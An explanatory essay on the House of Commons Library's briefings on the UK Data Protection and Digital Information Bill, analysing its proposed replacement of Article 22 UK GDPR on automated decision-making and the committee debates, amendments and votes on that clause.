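# The House of Commons Library briefing on the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill

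## The Library's briefings and the bill they explain

The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill was a UK government bill to revise the country's data protection law after Brexit. Ministers introduced it in July 2022 and replaced it with a revised version in March 2023, which lapsed when Parliament closed for the 2024 general election. Among many other changes, the bill would have replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the rule on fully automated decisions about people. Researchers at the House of Commons Library wrote three briefings on the bill for MPs. The last, from June 2023, covers MPs' arguments over the bill's clauses, including the one on Article 22.

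### The Library and its warnings

The Commons Library is a research and information service in the UK Parliament. It produces papers for MPs and their staff to help them examine legislation, develop policy and support constituents. Anyone can read the papers on the Library's website.

The Library usually publishes two papers on a government bill, according to UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, the official page for the first version. One comes out before second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's general principles, and the other after committee stage, when a small group of MPs goes through the text line by line. The papers are meant to be politically impartial and to contain factual information and a range of opinions.

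*Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (Woodhouse and Conway, 2023), the June 2023 paper referred to here as "the progress briefing", opens with a page of warnings. Lorraine Conway contributed the material on privacy and electronic marketing. The Library publishes briefings to support MPs in their work and warns readers not to rely on them as legal or professional advice. It makes every effort to be correct on the day of publication, but it accepts no liability for errors and does not necessarily update a paper afterwards. The warning about updates matters more for this bill than for most, because the government was still rewriting the text long after the Library had described it.

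### The vocabulary of data protection

The UK GDPR is the country's main data protection law. It is the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after Brexit. The Data Protection Act 2018 supplements it and has separate parts for the police and the intelligence services.

Both laws govern personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable living person, called the data subject. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and "processing" covers almost anything done with the data, from collecting it to deleting it. If a bank scores loan applications, the bank is the controller and each applicant is a data subject. The scoring is probably profiling, which means the automatic use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their finances, health or performance at work. The Information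 Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the rules.

The law gives extra protection to special category data, which includes data on a person's health, ethnicity, religion and political opinions. A controller may not use it unless an exemption applies. MPs hold a lot of this data because constituents write to them about matters such as illness, and one exemption lets them use it for casework. For an MP who lost their seat, the exemption ended four days after the election. John Whittingdale, the minister who took the bill through committee, told MPs that a defeated member trying to finish constituents' cases could be breaking the law on day five. The committee added a clause to extend the period to 30 days.

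### From July 2022 to the House of Lords

The bill grew out of a government consultation called *Data: A New Direction*. Ministers published their response on 17 June 2022 and introduced the bill on 18 July. In a written statement that day, *Data Protection and Digital Information*, the minister told MPs that the country could now "seize the benefits of Brexit" with rules that would protect citizens and ease burdens on businesses (Warman, 2022).

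Second reading was due on 5 September, and the Library had its first paper, CBP-9606, ready on 31 August. On the day of the debate, just after the Conservative Party had elected Liz Truss as its leader, the government announced that it would not go ahead. The official reason, given in the written answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*, was to let ministers consider the bill further. The law firm Wiggin recommended CBP-9606 to readers as in-depth analysis in *House of Commons Library publishes Research Briefing paper*.

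On 8 March 2023, the government withdrew the bill and replaced it with the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill. Donelan (2023), the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, credited the new text to "a detailed codesign process" with industry, business, privacy and consumer groups. In 5 Essex Chambers' *Dropped, again* (2024), barristers who had followed the bill from the start wrote that ministers had taken the opportunity "to tinker with the text".

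Woodhouse and Conway's account is closer to the barristers' than to the minister's. They write that much of the second bill is the same as the first, but they also report the Secretary of State's aims for the changes. The changes were meant to reduce the paperwork organisations had to complete to show that they complied with the law, and to let businesses that already had a lawful way of sending data abroad keep using it. They were also meant to make controllers surer of when they could use personal data without consent, and to increase public and business confidence in AI.

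The Library published its second paper, CBP-9746, in March. Woodhouse and Conway date it to the 28th, but UK Parliament's list of the bill's documents gives the 24th. Woodhouse and Conway refer readers to this paper for the policy background and for more detail on individual clauses.

MPs gave the bill its second reading on 17 April 2023. On the same day they passed a carry-over motion, without which a bill normally lapses if it is unfinished at the end of a parliamentary session. The committee then held eight sittings between 10 and 23 May, two of them to question expert witnesses. Written evidence came from bodies including the British Medical Association, the broadcaster Sky and the consumer group Which?, and Parliament numbered the submissions up to 41. The committee agreed to government amendments, mostly minor or technical, but to none of Labour's. On 9 June Parliament published the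 amended text, and the Library published CBP-9803, the progress briefing.

Little happened in public until the autumn. The government brought the bill back on 8 November for the new session and dropped "(No. 2)" from its title. It then amended the text heavily. Kowalski and Hunt (2023), in *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill moves to the House of Lords*, counted 240 government amendments introduced the day before the Commons was to finish with the bill. According to Wiggin's *UK Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, the bill grew from 224 to 300 pages. The Commons completed its remaining stages on 29 November, and the bill entered the House of Lords on 6 December. The House of Lords Library then took over the briefings with paper LLN-2023-0050, which summarises the amendments made in the Commons.

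| Date of text | Version of the bill | Library paper |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2022 | Bill 143 of 2022–23, the first bill | CBP-9606, 31 August 2022 |
| 8 March 2023 | Bill 265 of 2022–23, the No. 2 bill | CBP-9746, 28 March 2023 |
| 9 June 2023 | Bill 314 of 2022–23, as amended in committee | CBP-9803, 9 June 2023 |
| 8 November 2023 | Bill 1 of 2023–24, under the shorter title | None |
| 6 December 2023 | HL Bill 30 of 2023–24, as the Lords received it | LLN-2023-0050 (Lords Library) |

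Parliament's list also includes a "Briefing paper on progress of the Bill" dated 17 November 2023. This is probably CBP-9803 with a new date, since Woodhouse and Conway mention no fourth Commons paper in a summary that they or their colleagues revised in December 2023.

### What was in the bill

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Explanatory Notes* (2023) sets out the government's case that existing law was a "box-ticking" regime, which prescribed activities and controls when it should have encouraged a proactive approach. Part 1 of the bill was meant to address this. It would have given controllers a list of "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime or responding to emergencies, for which they could use data without first weighing their own interests against the data subject's. It would also have counted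 commercial research as scientific research, replaced the existing impact assessments for risky processing with new requirements, and changed the test for sending data abroad. Part 1 also contained the clause on Article 22.

The other parts of the bill were largely unrelated. One would have set up a framework for digital identity services, so that people could prove their identity online with the same confidence as on paper. Others would have raised the fines for nuisance calls and texts, reduced the pop-ups that ask for consent to cookies (small files that websites store on a visitor's device), and moved the registers of births and deaths in England and Wales from paper to an electronic system. "Smart data" schemes would have let customers have their data passed to other firms, for example to compare prices. The bill would also have made it easier for the police, security services and political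 parties to use personal data, and handed the ICO's work to a new body, the Information Commission. The government said all this would boost the economy by £4.7 billion over ten years.

The Library attributes that figure to the Secretary of State without comment. MPs had little to check it against, because the only impact assessment Parliament lists from before the second reading debate is the first bill's, which the government reissued on 9 March "pending updated revised version". Ministers later put the benefit at about £10.6 billion over ten years, in UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Information Sheet*. The increase is hard to interpret because the two estimates probably refer to different versions of the bill, and neither estimate is the Library's own.

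### How the progress briefing works

Two of the progress briefing's 35 pages cover the second reading debate. They report five speakers, all ministers or party spokespeople. Julia Lopez, for the government, described the bill as a move away from an "inflexible one-size-fits-all regime". Lucy Powell, for Labour, thought it made only minor changes to the GDPR and would make dense rules more complex. Labour, the Scottish National Party (SNP) and the Liberal Democrats were all worried about the power the bill gave to the Secretary of State and about "adequacy", the European Commission's finding that British law protects data well enough for it to flow freely from the EU. Labour and the SNP also objected to the wider use of automated decisions.

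Most of the remaining pages cover the committee's debates on Part 1, clause by clause, and about five of them deal with automated decisions. Woodhouse and Conway nearly always explain what a clause would do, describe an opposition amendment, give the argument for it and the minister's reply, and record the vote. Nearly all of the 153 footnotes cite columns of Hansard, the official report of debates, so a reader can check almost any statement against the speech it came from.

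The briefing's account of clause 7 is typical. People have a right to ask a controller for the data it holds on them, and a controller could refuse, or charge a fee, if the request was "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The bill would have changed this to "vexatious or excessive". Stephanie Peacock, Labour's shadow minister, moved three amendments. The first would have required controllers to explain a refusal. The second would have stopped controllers from citing a lack of resources if they could afford staff to handle requests but had neglected to appoint them. The third would have required the ICO to write a code with examples. Peacock cited fears among unions and campaigners that controllers might call any unwelcome request vexatious. Whittingdale replied that the new wording was clearer, that controllers could already take resources into account, and that they would still have to respond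 to every request. The account ends with the committee voting down all three amendments.

Woodhouse and Conway do not say whether the new wording was clearer or just made refusal easier, and it is not their job to judge. They use "claimed" of Lopez, Peacock and Whittingdale alike. The government's explanatory notes of December 2023 give at least a partial answer. In them, officials write that the new threshold would let controllers refuse or charge "more easily" where someone makes a request without intending to access personal information. This is much more candid than the minister's reply in committee, and an MP who had only the progress briefing would not have known it. An impartial briefing on a debate can report only what the speakers said, so when a minister tells the committee that the bill already does what an amendment asks for, readers have to check the bill to find out whether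 it does.

The progress briefing takes some care to use because it describes the bill at two different times. Its cover is dated 9 June 2023, but its summary covers events up to the bill's arrival in the Lords and gives the second reading there as scheduled for 19 December. The Library must therefore have revised the summary between 6 and 19 December. The summary stops about five months before the bill's end. The Library did not revise the pages on the committee in the same way, and they omit the powers that the government added in November to look for benefit fraud in data held by banks and to preserve a child's social media data after a suspected suicide.

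The clause numbers also changed. The clause on automated decisions is clause 11 in the progress briefing but clause 14 in the text that went to the Lords, where clause 11 covers the information controllers must give data subjects.

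## What the bill would have changed in Article 22

The clause on automated decisions would have replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Article 22 did not allow an organisation to leave an important decision about someone to a machine unless one of three exceptions applied. The clause's main effect would have been to allow this in most cases, as long as the person had ways to challenge the result.

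### A ban with three exceptions

Article 22 opened with a right. The wording is in Fieldfisher's *Article 22 Automated individual decision making, including profiling*, a law firm's copy of the text. People had the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision had legal effects for them or affected them to a similar degree. The next paragraph then switched the right off in three cases:

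- the decision was necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller;
- domestic law required or authorised the decision and laid down suitable safeguards;
- the person had given explicit consent.

Lawyers call Article 22 a ban with exceptions because the controller had to find an exception before it used the system, although on a quick reading it looks like a right that someone has to claim. If no exception applied, the controller could not take the decision solely by automated means, even if nobody complained. The regulator agreed. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* tells organisations that Article 22 restricts when they can make such decisions, and that they need to make sure an exception covers them.

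Article 22 applied only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but it did not define "solely". The ICO explained the term with examples. A decision is solely automated if a factory's system monitors a worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift, but not if a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The human must have discretion to alter the result, and a "token gesture" is not enough.

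A controller that relied on the contract or consent exception also had to let people put their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The Data Protection Act 2018 set out separate safeguards for decisions authorised by law. If a decision used special category data, such as health data, the controller also needed explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

### The four new articles

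The wording below is from HL Bill 30, the version that UK Parliament published when the bill reached the Lords in December 2023.

**Article 22A** defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and as significant if it has a legal effect or a similarly significant effect for the data subject. The definition of a significant decision stays close to the old law, so the ICO's examples are still useful: entitlement to housing benefit is a legal effect, the automatic refusal of an online credit application is a similarly significant one, and a recommendation for a television programme is unlikely to be either. The word "meaningful" was new to the legislation but close to what the ICO already expected.

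Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful would also have had to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The article leaves open whether such reliance would count for or against the controller. Heavy reliance would presumably count against it, since a manager who sees only a score has little to weigh up.

**Article 22B** would have kept the ban only for decisions that used special category data, leaving the existing limits on those decisions largely unchanged. A controller could not have taken a solely automated significant decision based even partly on such data unless it met one of two conditions. The first was that the data subject had explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The second was that the decision was in the substantial public interest and was also either necessary for a contract with the data subject or required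 or authorised by law.

Article 22B would also have restricted the use of the bill's new "recognised legitimate interests". Under Article 6 of the UK GDPR, a controller needs a lawful ground, such as consent or a contract, for any use of personal data. The most flexible ground is "legitimate interests", which covers an organisation's own purposes as long as the data subject's interests do not outweigh them. The organisation has to do that weighing itself. Clause 5 of the bill would have made recognised legitimate interests a separate ground, Article 6(1)(ea), with no weighing required for purposes listed in a new annex. Ministers could have added purposes to that list by regulations. Labour wanted controllers at least to publish a statement explaining why they relied on the new ground. Woodhouse and Conway report Whittingdale's reply that this would bring back something similar to the weighing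 assessment.

Article 22B would have barred a controller from taking a solely automated significant decision if it relied on a recognised legitimate interest for any of the processing behind the decision. Officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology point out in their explanatory notes that the controller could use a different ground, possibly ordinary legitimate interests. A company using that ground could still have automated its fraud checks, but it would have had to weigh its customers' interests first.

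Article 22C would have required controllers to have safeguards in place that gave data subjects information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards would have applied whatever the controller's lawful ground.

The article sets no deadline for any of this and does not list what the information must include. According to Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2023), the minister, Whittingdale, told MPs in committee that people would get the information "as soon as is practicable" after the decision, including whatever they needed to contest it. The explanatory notes are less definite, saying that "where appropriate" the duty "may include" notifying people afterwards or explaining the logic of the decision. They also say that a controller would have to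 review the decision and correct a wrongful outcome, which Article 22C does not spell out. However, the notes state that they are not part of the bill.

**Article 22D** would have let ministers make regulations for three purposes. They could have declared that a human is, or is not, meaningfully involved in certain cases, and that certain kinds of decision do, or do not, have a similarly significant effect. They could also have added to the safeguards, varied them or specified what would satisfy them, but they could not have removed any of the four in Article 22C. Both Houses of Parliament would have had to approve the regulations.

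The power over human involvement was the broadest, because Articles 22B and 22C would have applied only to solely automated decisions. If ministers had declared that some routine sign-off was meaningful human involvement, neither the restrictions nor the safeguards would have applied to any decision with that sign-off. The power over significance was narrower, because ministers could not have used it on a decision with a legal effect, such as the refusal of a statutory benefit.

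The clause also contained parallel rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies, but only for decisions with an adverse effect. These bodies could have withheld the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a human reconsidered the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

### The government's reasons

The officials' commentary on the clause explains the details better than the main change. They write that the new articles would no longer restrict automated decisions to the three circumstances, but the commentary gives no reason for this. Earlier in the notes, they give the government's general view that parts of data protection law create "barriers, uncertainty and unnecessary burdens" for businesses and consumers. The commentary doesn't apply this view to Article 22, but the connection is easy to see. A firm with a good reason to automate a decision,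 and no law authorising it, had to present the decision as necessary for a contract or collect explicit consent from everyone.

Officials justify the ministerial powers by saying that automated decision-making was advancing and spreading quickly, which might affect when a human could be said to have had a meaningful part in a decision. They add that society's expectations of what counts as a significant decision might change too, and that regulations could then clarify the law when necessary. This is a reasonable case for letting ministers update the definitions, but it does not explain why they needed to be able to narrow them as well as widen them.

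The notes also present the safeguards as a benefit in their own right, since people could challenge a significant automated decision "regardless of the legal basis" for it. The reason for the police exemption is that telling someone about an automated decision could reveal that they are of interest to an investigation.

### One rejected job applicant

Suppose an employer gives every job applicant an online aptitude test, and a program rejects those who score below a cut-off without anyone at the company looking at the results. The ICO uses almost the same case as an example of a significant decision, because the test determines whether someone can be considered for the job. The employer's lawful ground is ordinary legitimate interests, since it needs a shortlist and has concluded that the applicants' interests do not outweigh that need.

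The table compares the result under the old and new rules, and then changes one fact at a time.

| Facts | Old Article 22 | Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| The program rejects the applicant | Unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies | Lawful with the Article 22C safeguards |
| The program also uses health data | Unlawful without an exception, plus explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Unlawful unless a condition in Article 22B applies |
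| A manager approves the result without reading it | Same as the first row | Same as the first row |
| The employer relies on a recognised legitimate interest | The ground did not exist | Unlawful on that ground |

In the basic case, the employer's legitimate interest gives it a ground for using the data but is not one of the exceptions in Article 22. The employer's best argument under the old rule was that the test was necessary for entering into a contract of employment. That might have worked with 20,000 applicants, but with 50, someone could have read the applications instead. The bill would have made the argument unnecessary. The employer could have run the program, told applicants about the decision and had a human review it only if they asked, so a rejected applicant who did not ask would have stayed rejected.

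If the program uses health data, for example by marking the applicant down for a long sickness absence, the employer's legitimate interest would no longer be enough under the new articles. The employer would find it hard to rely on explicit consent, because someone who needs a job may not feel free to refuse. It could return to its argument about the contract, but it would also have to show a substantial public interest, and saving time on recruitment is unlikely to qualify.

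The manager who approves a batch of rejections unread would leave the decisions solely automated under either rule. The ICO would consider the approval a token gesture, and it would not be meaningful involvement under Article 22A. If the manager read each application and was free to overrule the program, the decision would fall outside both the old Article 22 and the new articles, and the applicant would have none of the safeguards in Article 22C. Employers therefore had a reason to overstate their managers' involvement, and a regulation under Article 22D could in principle have classed that involvement as meaningful.

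For the last row, suppose the employer uses the program to screen out fraudulent applications and relies on the recognised legitimate interest in preventing crime. The bill would have forbidden this even if the employer had offered every safeguard. The employer could have relied on ordinary legitimate interests instead, but it would have had to consider how a false accusation of fraud would affect an honest applicant.

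### The progress briefing against the bill's text

The House of Commons Library briefing summarises the clause in about a page, covering the three old exceptions, both definitions and the four safeguards. The summary is mostly accurate, but it slightly overstates one safeguard. It lists "notifying the data subject" after a decision, where Article 22C requires only "information about decisions".

Woodhouse and Conway's account differs from HL Bill 30 in two larger ways. They mention one ministerial power, to amend what counts as a significant decision, but Article 22D has three. They also list two conditions for special category data and leave out the contract route. The first condition is explicit consent, and the second is that the decision is required or authorised by law and is in the substantial public interest.

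The dates suggest that a later change to the text is not the explanation, although the government rewrote much of the bill after June 2023. The reprint that UK Parliament published on 8 November 2023, three weeks before the Commons made its last amendments, already has all three powers and the contract route, in the same words as HL Bill 30. The previous version was Bill 314, published on the same day as the progress briefing. UK Parliament lists notices of proposed amendments between the two versions but no other print of the bill, and there was no stage in those months at which MPs could have changed the clause.

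The clause numbers fit this account. Automated decisions were in clause 11 of the No. 2 bill. They moved to clause 12 in the November reprint because the committee had added a new clause 7 on MPs' casework, and to clause 14 in the Lords text after the Commons added clauses on international law and on searches for personal data.

The progress briefing contains more evidence that the powers were already there. Its footnote to the sentence about the ministerial power cites the first two paragraphs of Article 22D, the first of which is the power over human involvement. Two pages later, Woodhouse and Conway describe a Labour amendment, number 76, about the Secretary of State's ability to amend the safeguards. That amendment would have had little point if ministers had no such ability. The evidence on the contract route is weaker because it rests on the November reprint and on the lack of any reported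 government amendment to the clause in committee. Still, Woodhouse and Conway almost certainly simplified the text in both places.

The briefing's summary of the clause omits the contract route, which did little harm because a controller would have needed a substantial public interest to use it. It matters more that the summary includes ministers' power to redefine a significant decision but omits their power to redefine human involvement, which determines whether any of the protections apply. An MP who read only the summary would have missed this second power, though Labour's complaint about it appears later, in the debate on amendment 76.

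## Five disputes over the safeguards, and the government's answers

Labour and the SNP challenged the clause on automated decisions throughout its time in the Commons and lost every vote on it. Woodhouse and Conway record the committee's votes, all held on 16 May 2023, when the clause was still numbered 11.

| Subject | Proposal | Result in committee |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Keep clause 11 in the bill | Agreed, 10–6 |
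| Other people's data | Amendment 78: give "decision subjects" the rights of data subjects | Rejected, 10–7 |
| Notice | Amendment 77: tell people about their rights | Rejected, 10–7 |
| Notice | Amendment 120: tell people that a decision was automated | No vote |
| Definitions | Amendment 76: publish an assessment and the ICO's view before changing the rules | Rejected, 10–6 |
| Definitions | Amendment 75: require an ICO code on the key terms | Rejected, 10–6 |
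| Work | Amendments 121 and 122: make ministers consider ten principles | Rejected, 10–6 each |

Stephanie Peacock moved the Labour amendments and John Whittingdale answered for the government. The progress briefing summarises their main speeches but leaves out other MPs' questions to Whittingdale, which drew some of his weakest answers.

### Wider permission for automated decisions

At second reading, Lucy Powell told MPs that the bill weakened protection against automated decisions. According to Hansard, she was worried above all about work, where algorithms were allocating holidays and rating performance, and a low rating could lead to dismissal. Carol Monaghan of the SNP cited SyRI, a Dutch system that used data as innocuous as household water use to accuse people of benefit fraud. Water use is not special category data, so the bill's remaining ban on automated decisions using such data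 would not have covered a similar system in Britain.

Campaigners made the same case outside Parliament. In *Individuals at risk following new data bill*, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, accepted that automated systems can be quicker and more consistent but wanted clause 11 removed and Article 22 kept. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights group, argued in *Data Grab Bill will set back the UK economy and rights* that the public needed the existing law because public services, police and employers were using algorithms more. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, feared "vastly expanded" automation.

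The government wanted people to have "a right to specific safeguards, rather than a general prohibition", a phrase quoted in a summary by Jisc, the technology agency for UK universities. In Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Debate* (2023), Paul Scully, the minister who closed the second reading debate, gave the example of a program that refused someone a loan because it detected a high risk of fraud. The customer could contest the decision and ask for a human review, and the lender would have to reconsider if the refusal turned out to be unwarranted.

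This is a fair answer for a borrower who can wait for a review, although the old Article 22 already gave a review to anyone whose lender relied on a contract or consent. The law firm DAC Beachcroft summarised the critics' objection as being that the burden would fall on the consumer, who would have to bring a successful complaint against the company.

A right to contest one decision is also a poor way to find bias. Peacock told the committee about a recruitment tool that marked women down. Amazon had reportedly trained it on a decade of CVs, mostly from men. A woman who contested her rejection would see only her own result, not the pattern across applicants. Scully said the government planned separate regulations to let organisations use sensitive data to find and correct bias.

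In committee, Whittingdale said the clause would "boost confidence that the responsible use of this technology is lawful". Clearer guidance on the three exceptions might also have done that. He also said the change would reduce barriers to using data. That reason does support a wider permission, if one thinks more automation is worth the extra mistakes that people will have to challenge.

Some industry witnesses liked the bill's general approach. Bojana Bellamy, president of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank, told the committee that the GDPR was too prescriptive and that the bill gave organisations flexibility while keeping them accountable for outcomes. The position of techUK, the technology industry's trade body, is less clear, as Peacock named it and the Trades Union Congress (TUC) among the groups that had stressed the importance of Article 22 and of Article 21,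 the right to object to the use of one's data.

MPs debated the clause again at report stage on 29 November 2023, when the whole House considered amendments. Connected by Data's account of report stage (2023) records that an SNP amendment to remove the clause lost by 279 votes to 37, and that an alternative proposal by Labour's Chris Bryant, to extend the safeguards to partly automated decisions, lost by 273 to 195. No Labour MPs were listed on either side of the SNP vote, although Peacock had refused to support the clause in committee.

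The government replied to Bryant that partly automated decisions already had meaningful human involvement. This was true under the bill's definition, but it did not address how the machine's output can influence the person deciding. A manager may read an application properly and still give great weight to the low score printed beside it.

### People judged on other people's data

Data protection law gives its rights to data subjects. Labour argued that this left out people whom a system affects without using their data, and it wanted to call them "decision subjects". The idea came from Connected by Data, a non-profit company that campaigns for communities to have a say in decisions about data. Peacock used three of its examples:

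- a council or police force uses data about some residents to decide which roads to grit or where to patrol, and the decision affects everyone in the area;
- a company uses volunteers' mental health data to build a model that predicts illness from social media posts, and a recruitment agency uses the model to reject candidates who may take time off;
- a website charges an anonymous visitor more because similar visitors have been willing to pay more.

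Whittingdale replied that all these people were already data subjects because, even if a decision did not use their data, they were identifiable from personal data that somebody held. Damian Collins, a Conservative, asked about "lookalike" advertising, in which a platform finds people who resemble a company's existing customers. Whittingdale said the definition covered anyone affected by a decision based on another person's data. Chi Onwurah of Labour asked whether a decision subject could ever fall outside it. Whittingdale thought not, but said that if such a case arose, "obviously it will need to be considered". Woodhouse and Conway report only his first answer.

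These answers can be tested against the text of Article 22C. The version Parliament enacted in 2025, *Safeguards for automated decision-making*, covers a significant decision "in relation to a data subject" that is "based entirely or partly on personal data". The note explaining amendment 120 describes the decisions covered by the 2023 text in almost the same terms.

On this wording, Whittingdale was right about the job candidates. Their social media posts are their own personal data, so the candidates would have had the safeguards. The stricter rules for special category data might not have applied, because a social media post is not a health record. However, a court might have treated the model's prediction as health data. Peacock and Monaghan both mentioned the students whose exam grades were set by an algorithm in 2020. Those students were also data subjects, because each grade went to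 a named person, even though the algorithm drew on other pupils' past results.

He was wrong about the residents, because a person is a data subject only if the data relates to them, even if the decision affects them. A resident would have had no rights under Article 22C if the council held no data about them, and a gritting route is hardly a decision "in relation to" any one resident.

Labour's amendment would not have helped this resident much either. Peacock told Whittingdale that a decision might affect residents "who were not identifiable", but her definition of a decision subject began with "an identifiable individual". The amendment would therefore have protected only identifiable people whose data played no part in the decision. That group is probably small, since an organisation that makes a decision about a particular person nearly always holds some information about them. Labour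 had found a real gap, but most of it concerned decisions about whole groups, which individual rights are not well suited to address.

### Telling people about the decision

Amendment 77 would have required controllers to tell people that they could comment on an automated decision, contest it and ask for human intervention. Peacock argued that this would take no extra work, because controllers would be sending people information about the decision anyway. People cannot contest a decision they do not know about, and Monaghan's amendment 120 would have required controllers to tell people that an automated decision about them had taken place.

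Monaghan noticed that the explanatory notes promised notification only "where appropriate". She quoted Big Brother Watch, which called this "an unacceptable dilution of a critical safeguard". Whittingdale agreed that people should know about both the decision and the safeguards, but said Article 22C already provided for this.

Whittingdale's reply is better on amendment 120 than on amendment 77. Article 22C does not require people to ask for information about a decision, and a controller could hardly provide it without revealing that it had made one. But on its wording, the article does not require controllers to tell people about their rights. A company could have told an applicant that software had rejected them without mentioning that they could ask for a human to intervene. Whittingdale said people would get whatever they needed to contest the decision, but this was only his interpretation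 of the article.

His promise that the information would come "as soon as is practicable" is not in the article either, but it closely resembles section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018. Where the law authorised a fully automated decision, section 14 required the controller to notify the person in writing as soon as reasonably practicable. The bill would have repealed that section. According to Parallel Parliament, Whittingdale explained the repeal later in the same sitting by saying that the new articles would set out the safeguards instead. The bill would have given more people a right to information, but it would also have removed the law's plainest statement of when and how they should get it.

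Collins asked what someone could do if a platform had guessed their sexual orientation and let an advertiser use the guess. Whittingdale said they could complain, and could go to the Information Commissioner if they had not been properly informed, but that remedy is not much use to someone who never finds out what the platform did.

Monaghan did not put amendment 120 to a vote, but told the chair that she might "bring it back on Report". The SNP proposed the requirement again in November, but there was no vote then either. The progress briefing's passage on automated decisions lists notification among the bill's safeguards without mentioning amendment 120, so a reader would think the point Monaghan disputed was settled.

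### Who defines the key terms

At second reading, Labour's Rebecca Long Bailey objected to the ministers' power over human involvement. She called it a "Henry VIII" power, meaning one that lets ministers change an Act of Parliament by regulations.

Peacock showed why the definition mattered with the case of three British drivers whom Uber had dismissed after an automated system accused them of fraud. Uber said that humans had been involved, but the court found that their involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as Peacock quoted the ruling in Parallel Parliament's record of her speech. She credited Article 22 of the UK GDPR with the drivers' victory, although the court was in Amsterdam and applied the EU version. Her argument does not depend on which version applied. If a minister had declared a sign-off like Uber's meaningful, drivers in the same position would have had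 no safeguards to rely on.

Amendment 76 would have required ministers to consult and to publish an assessment of how a change would affect people's rights, particularly children's. The Information Commissioner would then have published an opinion, with reasons, and ministers would have had to consider it. Whittingdale replied that clause 44 already required ministers to consult the Commissioner before making regulations, and that Parliament would have to approve those regulations.

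Clause 44 covered the consultation but not the publication. Ministers could have gone ahead with a change the Commissioner had objected to, and MPs might not have learned of the objection before they voted. Parliamentary approval is also a limited check, because MPs and peers can only accept or reject regulations of this kind, not amend them. Peacock told Whittingdale that she was "not a big fan" of the procedure.

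Amendment 75 would have required the ICO to write a statutory code on the terms "meaningful human involvement" and "similarly significant", with examples of what did and did not count. Peacock wanted the code to contrast real human involvement with rubber-stamping, so that companies would have no excuse for confusing them. Whittingdale preferred ordinary ICO guidance, which the regulator could change more easily. He said the terms were "highly context-specific" and an absolute definition might leave out decisions that should be covered.

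This is a sensible point, and the regulator's evidence partly supports it. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, had told the committee six days earlier that the terms were open to many interpretations, that he could interpret them and that his office would have to issue guidance. But Whittingdale's argument also counts against the ministers' own power. If the terms depend so much on context that a code would be too rigid, regulations that settle their meaning would be more rigid still. Edwards addressed whether the ICO could apply the terms, not whether ministers should be able to change them.

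Vivienne Artz, another expert witness, made the best case for the power. Asked about ministers' powers to amend data protection law in general, she said they were necessary because technology, particularly generative AI, was changing so quickly. Amendment 76 would have left ministers free to respond to such changes, provided they first published their reasoning and the Commissioner's.

### Ten principles for work

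Labour's last two amendments were about employment. They would have required ministers making regulations on automated decisions to "have regard to" ten principles that Labour had prepared with the Institute for the Future of Work. Amendment 121 covered the UK GDPR, and amendment 122 covered the parallel rules for law enforcement.

Under several of the principles, employers should assess a system's effects and consult workers and their representatives before using it. They should use it to improve work, not for surveillance. Workers should know when, how and why an algorithm was being used. They should have control over data about themselves, access to a human review, and a written explanation of any decision. The remaining principles were a fair and trustworthy digital environment, protection of workers' health, freedom to use data and technology to organise, and help with learning new skills.

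Peacock's most detailed example came from a Worker Info Exchange report on 11 couriers whom Just Eat had dismissed after automated accusations of fraud (Parallel Parliament transcript, 2023). The company said they had left restaurants while still claiming waiting fees (the disputed payments averaged £1.44). GPS records showed that they had stayed nearby, usually in the car park, and had completed every delivery.

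Whittingdale said that clause 11 would make employers' duties clearer and let workers ask for a human to look at a decision. He added that technology at work also involved human rights, employment, and health and safety law, and that a data protection bill could not settle those questions. Onwurah asked when the wider legislation would come: "if not now, when?" Whittingdale pointed her to the government's White Paper on AI regulation, which was open for consultation until 21 June, and conceded that such things took "far too long". Connected by Data later told peers that parts of the bill conflicted with that White Paper.

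The couriers' case shows the limits of the government's reply. If no human had been meaningfully involved in their dismissal, Article 22C would have let them contest it, and they would presumably have won using the GPS records, but only after losing their work. The principles were meant to catch a faulty system earlier, through testing and consultation.

However, the amendments would not have forced Just Eat to do any of this, because they would have bound only ministers, and only when making regulations. Whittingdale was right that protecting workers properly would take broader legislation, but that was not a reason to reject such a light duty.

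### The combined effect

Critics also objected to how the rest of the bill would have affected people trying to challenge a decision. Peacock told the committee that the changes were each fairly small, but that together they would let controllers do more with data while explaining less and keeping fewer records.

Clause 17 would have replaced data protection impact assessments, which organisations have to carry out before using data in risky ways, with shorter assessments. Organisations would have had to summarise the purpose of the processing instead of systematically describing the processing itself. They would still have had to consider whether it was necessary, but not whether it was proportionate, and they would not have had to seek the views of the people affected. The Public Law Project had told MPs that the existing assessments were a key tool in court cases about unlawful uses of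 data. Whittingdale answered that organisations were best placed to judge their own risks, and the committee voted 10 to 6 against Labour's attempt to keep the existing rules.

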